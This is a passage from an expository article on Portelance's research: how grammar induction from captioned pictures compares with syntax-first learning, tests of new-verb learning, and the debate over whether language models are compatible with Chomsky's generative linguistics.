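Joint learning did far better than learning grammar first. The syntax-first score is not unusually low for this type of grammar, since earlier ones trained without pictures scored between 0.36 and 0.55 on other texts. Once the syntax-first model had settled on unsuitable categories and rules, adding pictures did not correct them. The semantics-first model learned a reasonable grammar after the switch, but its results varied much more from run to run.

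The joint model's lead over the always-right rule is much less impressive, at 0.05. English trees mostly branch to the right, so a learner that had discovered only this would already score 0.85. The joint model discovered it without being told, which is an achievement, but its score is little evidence that it learned much more. The preprint's standard deviations don't settle whether it did. The always-right rule has a standard deviation of 0.18 even though it produces the same trees every time, so these figures seem to describe differences between sentences rather than between training runs. On the other hand, some of the joint model's departures from the reference parses concern how "the" and an adjective attach to a noun, and linguists also disagree about the structure of noun phrases.

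Semantic bootstrapping is mainly a theory of how children find word categories, and joint learning had no advantage in finding them. Portelance and colleagues measured homogeneity, which is high when each of the model's categories contains words from only one conventional category, such as verb or adjective. The semantics-first and visual-labels models scored 0.90, the joint model 0.89 and the syntax-first model 0.87. On a measure that combines homogeneity with how well the words of each conventional category are kept together, the semantics-first model scored highest at 0.85, while the joint and syntax-first models tied at 0.82. Early access to pictures may help slightly with categories, as Pinker's theory predicts. The syntax-first model had no clear category for verbs, which may partly explain why its trees were so poor.

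The comparison also confounds the order of learning with the amount of joint learning, because the staged models used the joint loss for only half of their training. The syntax-first model's failure to recover suggests that order matters, but the semantics-first model might have caught up with more time. Giving every model the same number of passes with the joint loss would separate the two effects.

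### Results for new verbs

The second experiment was a version of the "gorping" test. The researchers chose 30 verbs and removed every sentence containing any of them from the training data, so "climb", for example, was as new to the models as "gorp" is to a child. Each of the 1,436 test items paired a sentence containing one of these verbs with two pictures, and the model had to choose the picture that matched the sentence. Half the sentences had a direct object.

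All the models chose correctly more often than not. The visual-labels model did much better than the rest, which suggests that the vision network limited the others. The semantics-first model improved abruptly when the grammar was introduced. A t-test on its five runs gave t(4) = 5.04, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The improvement was mostly in sentences with a direct object, which have more structure to use. A version that compared all possible phrases with the pictures, without a grammar, did no better than the original, so the improvement did not come merely from comparing phrases instead of whole sentences.

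These items are easier than the ones for toddlers, though. "She's gorping her!" contains almost no information besides its structure, while one of the test sentences is "Mike is happily climbing the pink slide", and a model that has learned the word "slide" can check for a slide. The syntax-first model caught up on this test as well, despite its poor trees. Portelance and colleagues suggest that a model only has to assign different structures to sentences with and without an object, even if those structures are wrong. If so, success on this test is weak evidence that a model has learned English grammar.

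A stricter test paired each picture with two sentences, such as "Jenny is waving to Mike" and "Mike is waving to Jenny". Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi had written the items for a 2021 study. Both sentences use the same words, so a model has to work out who is doing what to whom. Neither staged model did much better than chance before the switch, and both began to improve after it. This is the best evidence in the study for syntactic bootstrapping, especially because the semantics-first model had access to word order all along and had made little use of it. But the test had only 50 items, so someone guessing on all of them would score between 44 and 56 percent about two-thirds of the time. The models' scores also fluctuated considerably during training.

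### From clip art to children

Every sentence in Abstract Scenes describes the picture beside it, whereas parents often talk about things that are out of sight. Children also see a moving world that they can touch. Portelance and colleagues acknowledge that clip art may have made visual features easier to identify. They also tested only English. Japanese would be a useful comparison because its trees mostly branch left, so the always-right rule would fail badly. A high score on Japanese would show that the model can learn which way a language branches.

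It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires pictures. In 2024 Boyi Li and colleagues gave a text-only grammar-induction model word representations from a large language model, and it outperformed models trained with images. The large language model was trained on far more language than any child hears, so children may still need to see what people are talking about. But the result means pictures are only one way to supply the missing information.

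Portelance and colleagues propose that a learner needs no prior linguistic knowledge beyond a bias towards abstract categories. Their model starts with somewhat more, because its grammar guarantees that every sentence divides into phrases within phrases, which they list as one of their simplifying assumptions. The experiments therefore show how a learner might find the right phrases, but not how it comes to look for phrases. Followers of Chomsky could reply that a child who expects this structure already has an important part of Universal Grammar.

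The study includes no new experiment with children. To support joint learning, Portelance and colleagues cite evidence that children's vocabulary and grammar grow together, and that the brain regions that process grammar and meaning overlap. Both findings fit their proposal, but the first fits Pinker's theory almost as well, because in his theory vocabulary and grammar also help each other once the child has learned the first grammatical categories. The theories differ most about the period before that, when the child in Pinker's theory has no grammatical categories, but a joint learner would already be using rough guesses about structure to work out what words mean.

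## Work at HEC Montréal: language models and Chomsky's linguistics

At HEC Montréal, Portelance took up the broader question of whether language models show that Chomsky was wrong about language. Portelance and Jasbi (2024) answer no in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, arguing that the models are compatible with generative linguistics and even reinforce some of its basic tenets. They revised the paper in May 2025, and *Nature Computational Science* published it that September.

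### The dispute over Chomsky

The paper was part of a dispute that began in 2023, when the psychologist Steven Piantadosi released *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argues that large models undermine almost every strong claim generative linguists have made about innate knowledge. The models learn only by predicting text, yet they can write a coherent story about how an ant might sink an aircraft carrier. Researchers have also found patterns resembling grammatical trees in their internal states, although nobody built such trees into the models.

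Piantadosi also argues that a trained model is itself a theory of language. He compares it to a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance, and who writes one equation to cover both:

F(r) = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, they favour the second law, so setting α amounts to choosing a theory. A language model has billions of parameters like α, and training searches an enormous space of theories. Researchers then have to do further work to find out which theory the training arrived at.

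Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that the models don't explain how children learn language from so little input. Even at ten million words a year, their upper estimate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion words and word pieces used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. They add that similar behaviour can have different causes, so studying a language model may teach us as little about people as studying an airplane does about how birds fly. They also argue that a network nobody can interpret falls short of a scientific theory because it predicts without explaining.

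Kodner and colleagues also criticize tests such as BLiMP, which Chen and Portelance used to score their models. They found that two-thirds of the BLiMP sentences meant to test long-distance agreement put the subject right next to the verb. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model could get them all right by following that rule, without knowing anything about sentence structure.

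Kodner and colleagues' most general argument comes from the mathematics of learning. No learner can master every possible language from limited data in limited time, so a model that learned from only as much speech as a child hears would need helpful biases. They ask what those biases would be if not some form of Universal Grammar. But only biases specific to language would count as Universal Grammar in the sense that most of Chomsky's opponents reject.

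The argument continued in 2025. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) partly sided with Piantadosi and criticized Chomsky's Minimalist Program for lacking formal precision. Hao (2025) replied that rigour was not the problem, and that generative linguists needed to give outsiders a stake in their success. In *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, Ramchand (2025) objected that minimalism is only one branch of generative linguistics, and that other branches have long been precise and closely tied to computing. Portelance and Jasbi defend aims that come mostly from Chomsky, but don't tie them to minimalism or any other particular grammar.

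### Language models as grammars

Chomsky defined a language as a set of sentences, possibly infinite, built from a finite stock of elements, and a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones. Portelance and Jasbi point out that this definition leaves open what kind of device a grammar is. Chomsky has replaced his own grammars several times, so Portelance and Jasbi see no reason to exclude a neural network.

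Taken literally, though, the definition does exclude ordinary language models, because they give every word in the vocabulary some probability at every point and so can generate any string of words, including ungrammatical ones. Setting a minimum probability for grammatical sentences wouldn't solve this, as Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald show with an example in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. The model GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. A language model is therefore a generative model in the statistical sense, but something more is needed to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

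Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger ranked grammars by the patterns they can produce. Regular grammars, the weakest kind, can keep track of only a fixed amount of information. Context-free grammars can put phrases inside phrases without limit, and most linguists place human languages slightly above them. Portelance and Jasbi cite a 2023 study in which Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained networks on tasks from each level. Standard recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's large models, failed to generalize on tasks beyond the regular level. Networks with an added structured memory succeeded on some of the harder tasks. Portelance and Jasbi consider it too early to rank language models this way, but the result doesn't support their argument that ordinary language models make good grammars.

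### Three levels of adequacy

Generating the right sentences is only the lowest of Chomsky's three standards, which he called observational adequacy. Descriptive adequacy also requires the grammar to give each sentence the right structure. Portelance and Jasbi illustrate the difference with "pancakes or bacon and eggs". On a menu, this could offer either pancakes alone or bacon with eggs. It could also offer eggs with a choice of pancakes or bacon:

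- pancakes or (bacon and eggs)
- (pancakes or bacon) and eggs

A grammar that only strings words together can produce the phrase, but with just one structure, so it doesn't capture the ambiguity. A context-free grammar can produce it with two structures, one for each meaning.

Explanatory adequacy requires explaining why a learner arrives at one grammar and not another that fits the same data. Portelance and Jasbi say that to meet this standard, a model must learn from the kind and amount of language that children hear, and reach the same milestones in roughly the way children do.

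They extend the three standards to the rest of cognition with what they call the cognitive duck test, after the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. It drank, took food from people's hands and appeared to digest it, but Vaucanson had loaded the droppings in advance. His duck shows why behaviour isn't enough. A machine that behaves exactly like a duck is an observationally adequate model of one. A descriptively adequate model also has a duck's internal workings, and an explanatorily adequate model has both and develops as ducks do.

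In the May 2025 version, Portelance and Jasbi write that large models fall especially short on explanatory adequacy. The models need orders of magnitude more data than children and still have trouble with basic tasks such as understanding negation, which children learn early.

In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) writes that language models typically train on far more language than children receive, and that their abilities are less impressive when they don't. His evidence is a 2023 study in which Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech to children. The networks tended to form questions by word order instead of sentence structure, a mistake the children in Crain and Nakayama's study never made. But the training objective also matters. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2025 study in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used data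 from which earlier networks had learned the wrong rule for questions. With a more realistic training objective, networks learned the right one. However, those data were artificial, so the study doesn't show that speech to children is enough to learn the rule.

The remark about negation no longer fairly describes the best text models. It rests partly on a 2023 study of text models from around the time of GPT-3, and partly on an early 2025 study of models that match pictures to text. By April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald considered it self-evident that frontier models had mastered normal usage, and a model that regularly misread "not" could hardly keep up a long, coherent conversation. The text models' success with negation is little evidence about models that match pictures to text. It also doesn't make the text models explanatorily adequate, because they achieve it with far more text than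 a child needs.

### Discovering a grammar from data

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky distinguished three procedures that a linguistic theory might provide. A discovery procedure derives the grammar from a body of sentences. A decision procedure determines whether a proposed grammar is the best one for those sentences, and an evaluation procedure compares proposed grammars. Chomsky thought it unreasonable to demand a discovery procedure, and generative linguists have mostly written grammars themselves and compared them.

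Portelance and Jasbi argue that language models make discovery a realistic goal again. In their view, an untrained network is a theory of what a language can be, and training turns it into a grammar of one language.

Chomsky argued against statistical procedures of this kind by comparing two nonsense sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Only the first is grammatical, but he said any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English, since neither was likely to have occurred before.

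That is true of a model that only counts which words have followed which. If "colorless green" and "green colorless" never occur in its training text, it gives both sentences a probability of zero. But in 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that it isn't true of statistical models in general. His model predicted each word from the one before by way of hidden word classes:

P(next word | word) = P(class₁ | word) × P(next word | class₁) + P(class₂ | word) × P(next word | class₂) + …

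The model had 16 word classes, which it learned from newspaper text without grammatical labels. Even if "green" never comes before "ideas" in the text, words that behave like "green" often come before words that behave like "ideas". The model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than it gave the same words in reverse order.

Portelance and Jasbi defend statistical models differently. They accept that string likelihood, the probability of the words in order, has the same flaws in a modern language model as in one that counts words. They concede too much, since even Pereira's simple model could tell the two sentences apart, and a modern model uses far more context. The remaining flaw is the one in the snail example, where probability reflects how rare the words are as well as the grammar.

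They argue that critics have overlooked derivational likelihood, the probability of producing a string through a particular underlying structure. This probability is easy to find in a grammar-induction model like the one Portelance built with Reddy and O'Donnell, because the model has explicit rules. If it gives the two structures of "pancakes or bacon and eggs" probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001, the string likelihood is their sum, 0.00004. Only the separate probabilities show that the string is ambiguous and that the model rates the first structure three times as likely as the second.

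The argument is weaker for transformers. Portelance and Jasbi say that a transformer also has a derivational likelihood, given by all its connections and internal states, and that the problem is how to extract it. But those connections and states determine the probability of each next word, so the probability of a sentence given all of them is just its string likelihood. A transformer has a separate derivational likelihood only if its calculations amount to weighing different structures, and this needs to be shown.

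There is some evidence that they do something similar. Futrell and Mahowald point to experiments in which researchers find traces of grammatical structure in a model's internal states, then alter those states to see whether its output changes. They conclude that models trained on strings can represent more than strings. But Kodner and colleagues objected that researchers using such methods need to know what to look for, and Portelance and Jasbi agree. If linguists must supply the categories in advance, they have not yet discovered a grammar from data alone.

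This is why Portelance and Jasbi favour grammar-induction models, whose rules a linguist can read. But even these models don't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The neural versions usually give every possible rule some probability, so they can find a structure for almost any string of words. They are better suited to finding the most likely structure of a sentence, which is relevant to descriptive adequacy.

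### How little must be innate

The third part of the paper concerns Universal Grammar and starts from a proof that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences one at a time, guesses a grammar after each, and succeeds by eventually settling on the right grammar. He proved that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences can't be sure of succeeding, even if the language is known to have a regular grammar.

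Suppose, for example, that one possible language allows any number of "very"s before "good", and others set a limit of one, two, three and so on. If a learner who has heard up to five guesses that there is no limit, and the limit is five, no later sentence will show that the guess is wrong. A learner who always guesses the lowest limit that fits will keep raising the guess forever if there is no limit.

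Children do learn their languages, so something in Gold's setup must differ from their situation. They may consider only some of the possible languages, as early theories of Universal Grammar held. They may also get information about what is ungrammatical, or need only an approximately correct grammar. Gold's proof alone doesn't show that children have innate linguistic knowledge.

Chomsky later attributed language learning to innate linguistic knowledge, experience, and general principles such as efficient computation. In his Minimalist Program, he asks how little must be innate if the other two explain as much as possible. Portelance and Jasbi propose using language models to find out, since most start with little or no knowledge specific to language. Whatever the models systematically fail to learn becomes a candidate for what children know innately.

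This is a good way to generate hypotheses, a use for neural networks that Portelance and Jasbi had already recommended in their paper on language acquisition. It is much less reliable as a process of elimination, because a network can also fail for reasons unrelated to linguistic knowledge.

Several of Chomsky's defenders object that the models are the wrong kind of learner because they can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 by training models on altered versions of English. The models learned English more easily than any of the impossible versions, so they evidently have some biases that suit human language. Futrell and Mahowald describe these biases as mostly soft preferences that come from many sources, some of them useful for other tasks, and don't claim that they are specific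 to language. This fits Portelance and Jasbi's search for a minimal innate component, but it suggests the component may be very different from a set of grammatical rules.

### Compatibility or support?

In 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with commentaries and their response. Futrell and Mahowald present language models as a proof of concept for usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from experience with language. In a commentary, McCoy argues that the models can serve generative theories just as well.

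McCoy's evidence comes from a method for giving a network the biases that a generative theory predicts. He and his colleagues first train the network on many artificial languages that fit the theory, so that it learns similar languages quickly. In a 2020 study, they did this with a theory of how languages build syllables. The resulting network learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn patterns that are impossible under the theory, but it needed far more examples to do so.

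Futrell and Mahowald agree that a language model could contain generative structures, and say it would be "a striking victory for generativism" if ordinary models turned out to have learned them. But they deny that the models' success so far supports generativism, because the models come from a different tradition. A researcher who was training neural networks in the 1980s could fairly say that the approach had worked, as a generative linguist could have done if engineers had succeeded by scaling up minimalist grammars.

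Like McCoy, Portelance and Jasbi think neural networks can embody generative theories, but they prefer using networks with explicit grammars to training a bias into an ordinary network. They cite Futrell and Mahowald's article with approval and, like them, see language models as tools for linguists, not replacements for linguistic theory. Unlike Futrell and Mahowald, they say that generative AI "reinforces" the basic tenets of generative linguistics.

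Futrell and Mahowald are right about this. A usage-based linguist can also accept a broad definition of a grammar, so the fact that a language model fits it is no evidence for Chomsky's claims about people. If models do become successful discovery procedures, they will have done what Chomsky thought it unreasonable to demand. And a tool for finding out how much is innate might show that almost nothing is. Portelance and Jasbi do establish that a generative linguist can use language models without giving up the field's aims. In another abstract, which Mila lists under the title *"On the goals of linguistic theory"*, they are more cautious, saying that the role of AI models depends largely on one's position on adequacy, procedures and learnability.

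### Whether models could understand language

Portelance had already written about a related question at Stanford. In 2021 they, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and others wrote "Philosophy of Understanding", a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The chapter asks whether one could ever understand language, and explains that the answer depends on what understanding is:

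- For an internalist, it means forming the right internal representations in response to language.
- For a referentialist, it means being in a position to know what would make sentences true, which requires some connection between words and the world.
- For a pragmatist, it means being disposed to use language in the right way.

A pragmatist could therefore accept good behaviour as enough, while an internalist would want to look inside the model, much as descriptive adequacy requires. The referentialist view poses the most obvious problem for a model trained only on text. But models can also be trained to predict images, sensor readings and other data, which could help connect words to things. Potts, Portelance and their colleagues tentatively concluded that it was too early to rule out understanding in future models, especially ones trained on several kinds of data. Portelance later explored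 the same possibility on a small scale, using pictures.

### Other recent work

In the paper listed first on her Mila profile, written with Aaron Shah and Taimaa Kassab Bachi, Portelance returns to age of acquisition. Earlier research had found that a program forms more stable representations of words if it trains first on the words that children learn first. The three researchers tested whether age of acquisition itself was responsible. They compared several orders of training using Word2Vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it.

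Training on words in the order children learn them made the representations more stable early on than training in a shuffled order, but most of the advantage came from related properties, such as word frequency. The representations improved little on general tests of word similarity. They were better at predicting when children learn words, even after the researchers corrected for traces of the training order. This narrow benefit gives little reason to expect that teaching words in a child's order would make a language model better in general.

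The research planned for the Canada CIFAR AI Chair is broader, covering both human learning and better AI systems. The chair is part of a federal strategy called AI for All. HEC Montréal takes no position on AI risk or regulation in its announcement. In the compatibility paper, Portelance and Jasbi connect human learning and AI by suggesting that if researchers discover what innate knowledge helps children learn language, they could build it into AI systems so that they need less data. They also expect models that learn from images, and eventually from sound and video, to give a fuller picture of how people learn.
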